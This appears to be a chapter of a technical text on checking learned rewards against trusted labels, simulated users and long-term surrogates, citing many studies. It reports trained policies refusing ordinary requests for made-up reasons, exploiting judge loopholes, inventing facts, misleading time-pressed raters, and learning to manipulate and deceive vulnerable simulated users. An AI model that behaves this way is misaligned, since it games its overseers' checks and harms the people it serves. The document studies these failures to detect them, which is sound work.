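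A calibration curve fitted before training would give an estimate much closer to the true accuracy than the raw acceptance rate. Only 28% of accepted answers were correct before training, so the calibrated estimate can't exceed 28% however many answers the judge accepts. It comes to about 27%, which still wrongly suggests an improvement. With twenty labels, the residual test would detect the difference between the raw acceptance rate and accuracy at about seven standard errors, but it would need more than 300 to detect the remaining error in the calibrated estimate.

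Adding more judges is a weak substitute for trusted labels. Zhou showed the policy's wrong answers to models from two other families, and both accepted more of them after the policy's training than before. Even a panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. However, errors learned against one judge don't always fool another. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), errors that policies learned against larger Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, but errors learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it.

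General chatbot training can produce a gap between learned reward and trusted score without a collapse in quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against learned reward models of similar size. They used the average score of two reward models with 8 billion parameters as the trusted label, and put all scores on a common scale. They measured the share of the gain in learned reward that had no matching gain in the trusted score, which in the notation used here is the increase in $G$ divided by the increase in $\hat V$. At the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66% for the four combinations of policy and reward model.

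The trusted score mostly leveled off instead of falling. A share above 100% would mean quality had declined, as in the three-response example, where it is about 240%. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In one run, the unsupported share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so a test early in training would have been a poor guide to the final policy.

Developers don't seem to run such checks routinely. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier methods that used a judge's probabilities as rewards and finds none that measured calibration on the policy's own responses during training.

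### Errors that an average conceals

Scores can be wrong for some kinds of response even when the mean residual is zero. The old calibration curve in the three-response example passes the test under the starting policy, but it underrates accurate responses by 0.02 and overrates flattery by 0.58. The two errors cancel because accurate responses are 30 times as common. Once training makes flattery common, they no longer cancel.

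*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a judge that checked database queries written by a language model. On a random sample of 200 questions, the judge agreed moderately well with human reviewers (kappa = 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On 234 cases the judge had flagged, kappa was only 0.04.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately within subgroups or ranges of the score. This takes many more labels than testing the overall average. With a standard deviation of 0.385, about 116 labels are enough to detect an average gap of 0.1. Detecting the same gap in any one of ten groups, with a stricter threshold to allow for ten tests, takes about 197 labels per group, or nearly 2,000 in all. The developer also has to think of the right groups in advance.

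A small sample can easily miss rare but severe failures. If one response in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing one, and about 3,000 labels are needed for a 95% chance. Even then, a single bad response barely moves the mean. A developer can label suspicious responses more often, as long as each label's weight in the average is divided by its chance of selection. But this works only if the bad responses look suspicious.

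Specially written prompts can help detect specific failures. Wang and colleagues asked their models about some 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Policies trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against another did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The main prompt set rarely contains questions about nonexistent things, so labeling a random sample of its responses would have revealed little about the inventions.

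A failure that is rare in one checkpoint can also become common later. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), one judge accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. The policy began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy produced only 5 exploitative responses in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit. In either case, a test on the starting policy might miss the loophole.

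### When the trusted labels are wrong

The residual test compares scores with labels, so it can't detect an error that both share. The full error of the score-only estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(S)]-V(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(S)-Y]}_{\text{tested}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-r(x,y)]}_{\text{untested}}$$

Suppose that the trusted raters also like flattery and give it 0.70, although its true reward is 0.20. The test would then find a gap of 0.11 for the heavily trained policy instead of 0.36. It would miss the remaining 0.25, which is error in the trusted labels.

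Using a stronger model as the trusted rater carries this risk. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges scored responses directly, while others first reasoned in text, as the larger model does. Liu and colleagues then trained policies against each kind of judge.

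Policies trained against the direct judges earned almost perfect scores from them while the larger model's scores fell. A residual test would have detected this. Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from the larger model too, but they did so by refusing ordinary requests for made-up reasons and praising the refusal. The test would have detected little wrong with these policies, and Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs. One of these policies also beat a commercial model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

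Agreement with the standard before training did not reveal the difference. A direct judge that received scoring guidelines from the larger model scored 89.7 on a measure of agreement with that model, and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. A strong model's verdict is also not interchangeable with a person's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons, though some of the disagreement must come from differences between people.

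Human labels can also be unreliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to check each computer program. After RLHF, the models' outputs were hardly more accurate, but people approved of them more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% for one version of the question-answering model, and the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

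The cause of this result is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims, though a longer version of their critique describes this evidence as partial. The critique weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But it concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models, so it leaves in place the finding that people under time pressure accepted many more wrong answers from some models than from others.

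Later work makes it hard to treat human labels as fixed. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their stated preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing datasets, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a shift of more than 0.13, over twice the 0.05 gap that takes 465 labels to detect, so at that level of precision the choice of raters can matter more than their number.

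A bias that trusted raters share with the original annotators is especially troublesome because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training initially makes a model more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief if, among the starting policy's responses, those that endorse the belief have a higher average learned reward than those that don't. A developer can therefore check for the problem before training by comparing the average learned rewards of responses that agree with a false statement and responses that correct it. The check requires prompts for which the developer already knows the truth.

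When answers can be checked, changing the judging procedure can produce much better labels. Zhou prompted a judge model to recompute each answer and reject it if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given. The judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, so it already had the ability to catch the errors. On harder programming tasks, the same procedure helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

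## Simulated users

Trusted labels are judgments of responses that a policy has already written. Judging a whole conversation also requires someone to reply to the policy, and judging a delayed effect requires knowing what later happens to the user. A user simulator is a program that produces behavior, ratings or both in place of a real person. Recommender researchers use simulators to try policies that would be slow or risky to test on real users.

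### Inside a recommender simulator

Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RecSim*, introduced a Google platform for building recommender simulators. As Mladenov and Hsu (2019) explain in a post about the platform, one round of a simulation goes like this:

1. A user model supplies a person with a state, such as interests, satisfaction and a time budget. The recommender sees only part of this state.
2. The recommender shows a list of items. A document model has given each item features such as topic, length and quality.
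3. A choice model determines which item the person picks. A response follows, such as viewing time, and it can depend on features that the recommender can't see.
4. A transition model updates the person's state, and the next round begins.

The Choc-Kale model, described in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), shows what the transition step adds. "Chocolate" items are immediately appealing but reduce engagement over time, while "kale" items do the opposite. The person's state is a running total $p$ of past exposure, which fades by a factor $\beta$ each round:

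$$p_{t+1}=\beta p_t+1\ \text{(kale)},\qquad p_{t+1}=\beta p_t-1\ \text{(chocolate)},\qquad s_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau p_t}}$$

Satisfaction $s$ rises with $p$, and $\tau$ sets how sensitive the person is. (This S-shaped curve is the version in *FedSlate* (2024), which runs the model in RecSim.)

Suppose $\beta=0.9$, $\tau=0.2$, and a user watches for $10s$ minutes when shown chocolate and $7s$ minutes when shown kale. A new user starts at $p=0$.

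| Minutes watched | Session 1 | Session 3 | Session 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chocolate | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Always kale | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

A reward model fitted to minutes in the current session would score chocolate higher than kale at every level of satisfaction. A two-session experiment would also favor chocolate, because kale's total viewing time doesn't catch up until the fifth session. If the true reward is long-run viewing time, the learned reward has missed a delayed effect. The researcher knows the exact size of the error because they wrote the formulas. The best policy recommends kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate once it passes a certain level.

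### Language models as users

A simulator with handwritten rules can only show behavior that its author thought of. Some researchers therefore fit simulators to logs, but these simulators can lose the differences between people. KuaiSim, for example, simulates clicks, likes, comments and departures from a video app. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that KuaiSim's simulated clicks varied little from user to user, although likes depended more on individual preferences.

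Language models are another way to get varied behavior. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Agent4Rec, a system in which a language model simulates 1,000 people based on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. Each simulated person goes through recommendations page by page, chooses what to watch, rates it, and decides when to leave. They can also answer interview questions about the experience.

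Later systems simulate more of a person's circumstances. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi et al., 2026) presents ContextSim, which gives each simulated person a daily schedule with places, goals and a budget, and trains the language model to explain real users' past choices. In the MovieLens data, the click rate is 0.11 in the morning and 0.35 in the evening. Agent4Rec produced a rate of 0.25 at all hours, while ContextSim's rate rose from 0.16 to 0.37. ContextSim also predicted ratings more accurately, with a root mean squared error of 0.45 stars compared with 0.76 for Agent4Rec.

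The choice of language model can matter as much as the design of the agents. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built agents that look at film posters and simulate fatigue as they browse. The agents clicked on 9% of randomly chosen films when run on GPT-4o-mini and 29% when run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each language model, they still ranked the recommenders in the same order as standard accuracy measures did. But those measures are calculated from old ratings, so the agreement doesn't show that the agents can predict the results of a live test.

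### How realistic a simulator has to be

What a simulated user needs to do depends on its purpose. A company may want to forecast how real people will react to a change. A chatbot developer may need a simulated user to take the other side of a conversation. A researcher may want to test a detector, such as an off-policy estimator or a residual test, in a simulation where the true reward is known.

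Forecasting is the most demanding use because any mistake about people directly affects the forecast. In the Choc-Kale example, kale eventually produces five times as much viewing time as chocolate. If real people were much less sensitive, with $\tau=0.02$ instead of 0.2, kale would produce 3.8 minutes and chocolate 4.5, so relying on the forecast would have meant choosing the wrong policy.

A simulated user has to be realistic in the ways that affect the chatbot. The exact wording of a complaint may not matter, but a simulated customer who never complains won't show how the chatbot handles complaints.

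A detector test needs much less realism because its result is about the detector. The researcher can run the simulation at $\tau=0.2$ and at $\tau=0.02$, and compare the detector's output with the correct answer each time. A detector that relies on the first two sessions will rate chocolate higher both times, so it fails at $\tau=0.2$. The researcher can learn this without knowing the $\tau$ of real people, as long as some real effects might be delayed in a similar way.

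*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses synthetic users for the same reason. These users give feedback according to how varied their recommendations are. Real people may care much less about variety, but the researchers know from this rule which policy is best, so they can check whether their algorithm finds it.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the real problem may include difficulties that the simulation left out, such as hidden confounding, noisy ratings or an exploit that never appears in the log. Researchers can add these one at a time to find out which ones make the detector fail. RecSim suits this approach well because high-fidelity simulation of all user behavior is not one of its explicit goals, as Mladenov and Hsu note.

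### Forecasting live experiments

Several papers from 2026 compare the behavior of simulated users with the results of real changes. In *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) studied 20 online shops on Shopify that had changed their visual theme. For each shop, they built 600 simulated shoppers from records of its real visitors and sent them through both versions of the site in a live browser. They then compared the change in how often the simulated shoppers added something to their cart with the change among real shoppers.

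The two changes had a correlation of 0.64 and went in the same direction in 69% of shops. Both figures depended on details of the simulation. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the agents had no memory of earlier steps in a visit. Without this memory, nearly half of the agents whose behavior differed between themes were stuck in loops. The correlation was 0.27 when the shopper profiles came from similar shops instead of the shop itself.

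This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the shops count as 20 independent observations, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.84. The researchers measured the real changes with before-and-after comparisons, not randomized tests, although they excluded shops with promotions, seasonal effects or other obvious causes of a change. They also chose shops where customers' behavior had measurably changed, which makes the direction easier to predict than in a typical test.

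In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used 67 randomized marketing tests from a large online store. For each test, they created 1,000 agents, each based on a real customer in the test, and asked whether the agent would click on the old banner and on the new one. The agents correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of tests, almost the same share as in SimGym.

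Hut and Masoero show that this figure means little. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time. Some of the agreement arose because the simulation tended to predict improvements and most of the measured effects were positive. Many of the real effects were also so small that repeating the experiment would reproduce its direction only 69% of the time. When Hut and Masoero sorted tests into "launch", "don't launch" and "inconclusive", the simulation matched the real decision in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

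The agents also reacted far too strongly. The average error was several times as large as a typical real effect. To fix this, Hut and Masoero simulated customers' behavior before each test, compared it with what those customers had done, and fitted a correction. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error (after subtracting measurement noise) by a factor of about 77. But when real effects are close to zero, shrinking every prediction toward zero also reduces the error a lot, so the improvement doesn't show that the simulation can be used to tell a good banner from a bad one.

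Bougie and colleagues simulated 55 past tests on a food recommendation platform, with one agent for each real participant. ContextSim predicted how many pages people would visit, and across the tests its predictions had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those of earlier simulators, including Agent4Rec. They then used ContextSim to choose settings for a live recommender. The average viewing ratio rose from 0.521 to 0.589, compared with 0.535 for settings chosen using a standard accuracy measure. This live result is more useful evidence than a correlation because it concerns the decision a company would make.

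Simulated effects can also be too small. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) found that raw language model responses recovered only 39% of the human effect in an archive of tests from the website Upworthy. A correction learned on banner clicks would therefore make these estimates worse.

### Conversations with simulated customers

The most detailed comparison of simulated chatbot users with real people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent for things such as changing a flight booking or returning a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the part in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language model simulators, keeping the agent the same.

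They combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe the customer's behavior: communication style, how much information they give, how they handle clarification, and how they react to errors. The others measure how closely the agent's success rates and the customer's ratings match those with real people. For a behavior that occurs at rate $M$ in the simulation and $H$ among people, the score is

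$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 49.0% of turns were polite when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, and special training didn't close the gap. UserLM-8B, a model trained to write the user's side of conversations, scored 62.0. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training drew on 384,000 human conversations.

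The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave names and order numbers at once, while real people often began with a vague request. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

A simulator can predict task success fairly well while sounding quite unlike a customer, a difference that the combined index obscures. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent's success rates were off by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, not much worse than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people.

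Simulated ratings were also inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations that people had rated. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the width of the scale, and the overall score by 18%. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, but slightly underestimated task success.

The benchmark's automatic check could not replace human judgment because the two often disagreed. Of the conversations that failed the check, people judged 71% to be successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

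A better prompt may not fix the simulators. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues added a description of the differences they had found to GPT-5-mini's prompt. Some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

An average success rate can look accurate even when the estimates for individual tasks are badly wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The simulated success rate averaged 50% by design, and the rate with participants in the United States averaged 45.2%. At a given difficulty level, however, the simulated rate was off by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

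| Difficulty level | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |

Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers sorted them. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts, which would put it in the hardest group by bad luck. Sorting explains less of the error at the moderate level, because 60% is close to the simulator's average of 68% over all the shopping tasks. With three tasks per level, one unusual task could change either figure considerably.

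The simulation also represented some people better than others. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the agent succeeded less often. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. The choice of simulator also affected the success rate, which rose from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the customer.

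### Looking for flattery and frustration

A developer might use simulated users to check whether training has made a chatbot more annoying or more flattering. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this check would usually miss part of the problem. Simulated customers use less accusatory language than real ones and rate the experience more favorably, so they would probably report too little frustration. A simulator that is too easily pleased would probably also object to flattery less often than people do, but this is less certain because neither study compared a flattering chatbot with an honest one.

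Suppose people object to 40% of flattering responses and 5% of others, while simulated users object to 10% and 4%. In the three-response example, training raises the share of flattering responses from 2% to 49%.

| | Objections before training | Objections after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | 22.2% | 16.5 points |
| Simulated users | 4.1% | 6.9% | 2.8 points |

The simulation shows an increase of 2.8 points, which is almost six times too small. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a developer would need about 66 conversations per policy with people, or about 1,000 with simulated users. The larger number may be acceptable because simulated conversations are cheap. But the developer shouldn't use the simulated increase as an estimate of the real one, or be reassured by a result of zero.

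The bias depends on what the developer counts. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns when it played the customer, compared with 8.4% for people. A developer who counted changes of approach as a sign of frustration could therefore overestimate frustration from the simulation. Task failure could also be overestimated, because GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly lower than people did.

A constant bias would cancel in a comparison of two policies, as long as the ratings don't reach the top of the scale. In the example, the bias doesn't cancel because simulated users are only slightly too tolerant of ordinary responses but much too tolerant of flattery. To correct for this, the developer needs human reactions to both kinds of response.

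### Simulating changes in preferences

Simulated users' preferences can also change. *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020) uses a RecSim environment in which a user's interests grow stronger during a session. A recommender that plans ahead could exploit this by steering users toward interests that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a person values science videos at 0.7 and outrage videos at 0.4. After a month of mostly outrage videos, they value science at 0.4 and outrage at 0.8. A recommender that shows outrage now achieves a satisfaction of 0.8, more than the 0.7 it could have achieved by showing science all along. But by the person's original preferences, the outrage videos are worth only 0.4. Asking people how satisfied they are now wouldn't reveal this loss, but a simulation can record the videos' value under both the original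 and the current preferences.

Recommender researchers have proposed estimating such preference shifts before deployment. They fit a model to logged interactions and use it to predict how people's preferences would change under a new policy. They then penalize policies whose predicted shift departs too far from one they consider safe, such as the shift that would happen without the recommender's influence. In simulations, this approach avoided manipulative policies while still producing engagement.

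Preferences are hard to infer from real data because logs record only choices. If someone clicks on more outrage videos, they may have come to like them, or the recommender may have offered little else. Experimental psychology can narrow the possibilities. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and their satisfaction tends to return to its usual level after a change. But a model that includes these patterns can still be wrong about a particular person.

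*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easier to manipulate than others. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive ways to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately. Further safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

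An average over all users can easily miss a reward error that affects only a few of them. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and the learned reward overstates the value of responses to them by 0.75 but is right about everyone else, the average gap is only 0.015. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a residual test on random users would need about 3,500 labels to detect that gap. A few labels from vulnerable users would be enough, but a developer rarely knows who they are. A researcher running a simulation does know, and can check whether a detector finds them. The simulated users don't have to be realistic in every respect for this check, but they would for an estimate of how often real chatbots manipulate people.

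Current recommender simulators still have trouble simulating long periods. Bougie and colleagues suggest that ContextSim may need to model lasting changes in preferences before it can be used for longer simulations, especially with recommenders that adapt and influence people over time.

### Rating with hindsight

A rater who sees only a response has to guess its consequences, and the response itself can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) therefore simulates the consequences and shows them to the rater before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about purchases, restaurants and online courses, with two standard training algorithms. It produced better-aligned models than ordinary RLHF in both simulated experiments and human evaluations.

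The homework example shows how this works. Suppose a student rates a complete solution at 0.9 and a hint at 0.6 when asked immediately. With the solution, the student has a 50% chance of passing the exam, and with the hint a 70% chance. Once they know the result, they rate the help at 0.9 if they passed and 0.1 if they failed. The average ratings are then

$$\text{solution: } 0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.50,\qquad \text{hint: } 0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$$

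The hint now gets the higher rating. The simulation only has to predict that the hint gives the student a better chance of passing, not the exact probabilities. If it predicts a 70% chance in both cases, the two ratings are equal, and the method doesn't add the information it was meant to.

Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, hindsight reduces the incentive to mislead the rater even when the AI's own world model simulates the consequences. A chatbot that hides a product's flaw can raise a shopper's expectations, but the simulated purchase can still reveal the flaw. Simulated hindsight protects against misleading responses better than against honest mistakes. If the model has never learned that copying solutions leads to worse exam results, simulating the exam won't help.

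### Errors shared with the reward model

A simulator may make the same errors as the reward it is supposed to check, especially if both come from the same family of language models or learned from the same feedback. As with trusted labels, comparing the two does not reveal the errors they share. In the three-response example, if the simulator rates flattery at 0.75 instead of 0.20 and is right about the other two responses, the heavily trained policy appears to have a gap of 0.09, but the true gap is 0.36.

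Some simulators explicitly link clicks to satisfaction. The instructions for the advertising simulator in *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) require its parts to be consistent, so a click normally implies a satisfaction score of at least 3 out of 4, and any exception needs an explanation. This makes the simulated person coherent, but it also means that the satisfaction score will rarely reveal clicks that people regret.

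Using another language model to check the simulator doesn't remove the problem. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the human side of 795 real conversations. The realism scores, and in some cases the ranking of similar simulators, depended on which language model was the judge. Simulators with high realism scores could also differ from people in how varied their vocabulary was.

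The best reply to the circularity objection is to compare the simulator with human data that wasn't used to build it. Suppose that people rate 200 of the heavily trained policy's responses, and that ratings of the same response vary by 0.3. The simulator's ratings would be about 0.27 higher than theirs on average, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.33. Adding this to the apparent gap of 0.09 puts the true gap between 0.30 and 0.42, provided that the people's ratings are right on average. This interval holds however many errors the simulator and the reward model share, because the human ratings measure the simulator's error directly.

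Persson gives conditions under which a similar correction works for A/B tests. The relationship between simulated and human responses, learned from one group of people, must also hold for the people and versions under test, but the responses themselves don't have to match. In the Upworthy data, where the raw simulated responses had recovered 39% of the human effect, calibration recovered the rest. Persson also provides a test that can detect when one of the conditions fails, and a bound on the error when the two groups only partly overlap. Long-term outcomes are harder to estimate, because the simulated response has to stand in for something people haven't yet experienced.

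Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing many agents using simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and both easy and hard cases. They also advise testing a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it. As with trusted labels, the human ratings have to cover the current policy's responses, because training can change the simulator's average error.

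## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term signals

Companies that run recommenders usually forecast delayed effects from real behavior. They test a change for a week or two, record signals such as clicks, ratings and return visits, and combine those signals with older data to predict an outcome months away. A short-term measurement used this way is called a surrogate. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers in cancer trials, for example, use tumor size to predict survival.

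### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction. Their method needs two datasets. The historical one contains the short-term signals $S$ and the long-term outcome $Y$ for each person. The other is an experiment that randomly gives people the old version ($A=0$) or the new one ($A=1$). It records $S$ but ends before anyone knows $Y$. Both datasets can also include background characteristics $X$, such as age or past use. The calculation has three steps:

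1. Using the historical data, fit a model $m(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,X=x]$ that predicts the long-term outcome from the signals and background characteristics.
2. Apply the model to each person in the experiment. The prediction is that person's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index under the old version from the average under the new one:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}m(S_i,X_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}m(S_i,X_i)$$

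If the model is linear and has no background characteristics, this is the same as multiplying the change in each signal by its coefficient and adding the results. The first step is like fitting a calibration curve to a judge's scores, except that a delayed outcome replaces the trusted label.

The estimate equals the true long-term effect, apart from sampling error, if three assumptions hold:

- **Random assignment.** The version that people get doesn't depend on how they would respond to either one, given $X$. A properly run experiment guarantees this.
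- **Surrogacy.** The signals carry the whole effect of the change. Among people in the experiment with the same signals and background, the version they used gives no further information about the outcome: $Y\perp A\mid S,X$.
- **Comparability.** The relation between signals and outcome is the same in both datasets. If $D$ marks which dataset a person belongs to, then $Y\perp D\mid S,X$. The historical data must also include people with the kinds of signals that appear in the experiment.

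Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't show whether these assumptions are false. Neither dataset contains both $A$ and $Y$, so an analyst can't check whether the new version affects the outcome in a way the signals don't capture.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program that began in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomized trial with 5,445 people had found that the program raised quarterly employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set this result aside and tried to predict it with an index fitted to data on 13,725 people from three other places. Using six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that the short-term signals don't explain. Since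 this is only one program, they propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

### A reversal of sign

Suppose a chatbot developer wants to know how a new model will affect retention, the share of users who are still active after six months. (Retention may be a poor measure of what people want, but it is the outcome of interest here.) Historically, each extra percentage point of responses with a thumbs-up has been associated with an extra half point of retention. The new model flatters people, and its thumbs-up rate is four points higher, so the index predicts that retention will rise by $4\times0.5=2$ points.

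But people also trust the flattering model less, which lowers retention by three points without affecting how often they click thumbs-up. The true effect on retention is $2-3=-1$ point. Surrogacy has failed because, among people who give the same number of thumbs-up, those who use the new model are less likely to stay than those who use the old one.

The index's precision makes its wrong estimate look conclusive. Suppose each version has 10,000 users, about 60% of people stay, and thumbs-up explains 10% of the variation in who stays. The 95% interval around the index runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 points, which excludes zero. A developer who waited six months and measured retention directly would get an interval centered on the correct value, −1, but it would run from about −2.4 to 0.4 and so include zero.

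Athey and colleagues bound the error that a failure of surrogacy can cause when comparability holds. If the direct effect is at most $c$ in either direction, the true effect lies within $c$ of the index's prediction. To be sure that the predicted +2 has the right sign, the developer would have to use knowledge from outside the data to rule out a direct loss of two points or more. For a yes-or-no outcome such as retention, the data alone also give bounds, but in this example they would run from roughly −80 to +80 points.

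Adding more signals can reduce the prediction error. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. If past ads were informative, clicks and purchases rose together, but a clickbait ad can raise clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site would reduce the error. The chatbot developer could likewise add a signal that falls when people lose trust, such as how often they bring the model a serious question. If each one-point drop in this signal has gone with a 0.6-point drop in retention, and the flattering model lowers the signal by five points, the new index predicts a retention change of $2-3=-1$ points. This only works if the developer has thought of the right signal.

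Even a rich set of short-term signals may not be enough to predict the long-term effect of a permanent change. A new model continues to affect people after the experiment ends, and signals from the first two weeks can't reflect the effect of the model's flattery in the third month.

### When signals and outcomes share a cause

An index can also get the sign wrong when the change affects people only through the signals. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) give the example of a streaming service where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Part of the historical relation between watching and staying is therefore due to free time, so the index overestimates how much an increase in watching will improve retention. If each point of thumbs-up adds only 0.1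 points of retention, a four-point gain adds 0.4 points instead of the 2 that the index predicts.

This kind of confounding violates surrogacy. Suppose a new version gets everyone to watch two more hours a week. People who watch ten hours with the new version would have watched only eight with the old one. On average, they have less free time than people who watch ten hours with the old version, so they are less likely to stay. The version therefore predicts the outcome even among people with the same signal. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) warn against testing surrogacy by checking whether the version still predicts the outcome once a regression includes the signals. Confounding can make this test fail even when the version has no direct effect on the outcome.

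A more extreme case is the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the surrogate but harms the outcome. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen if a change greatly increases engagement among people who would have stayed anyway but slightly reduces it among people close to leaving.

| | Share of users | Change in thumbs-up | Retention per point of thumbs-up | Change in retention |
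|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 80% | +5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Close to leaving | 20% | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Everyone | 100% | +4 | | −0.4 |

With the historical coefficient of 0.5, the index again predicts a gain of two points, but retention falls by 0.4.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that adding short-term signals makes it more plausible that a treatment affects the long-term outcome only through those signals. But extra signals don't necessarily remove a hidden common cause of the signals and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index that allows for hidden causes but requires other assumptions.

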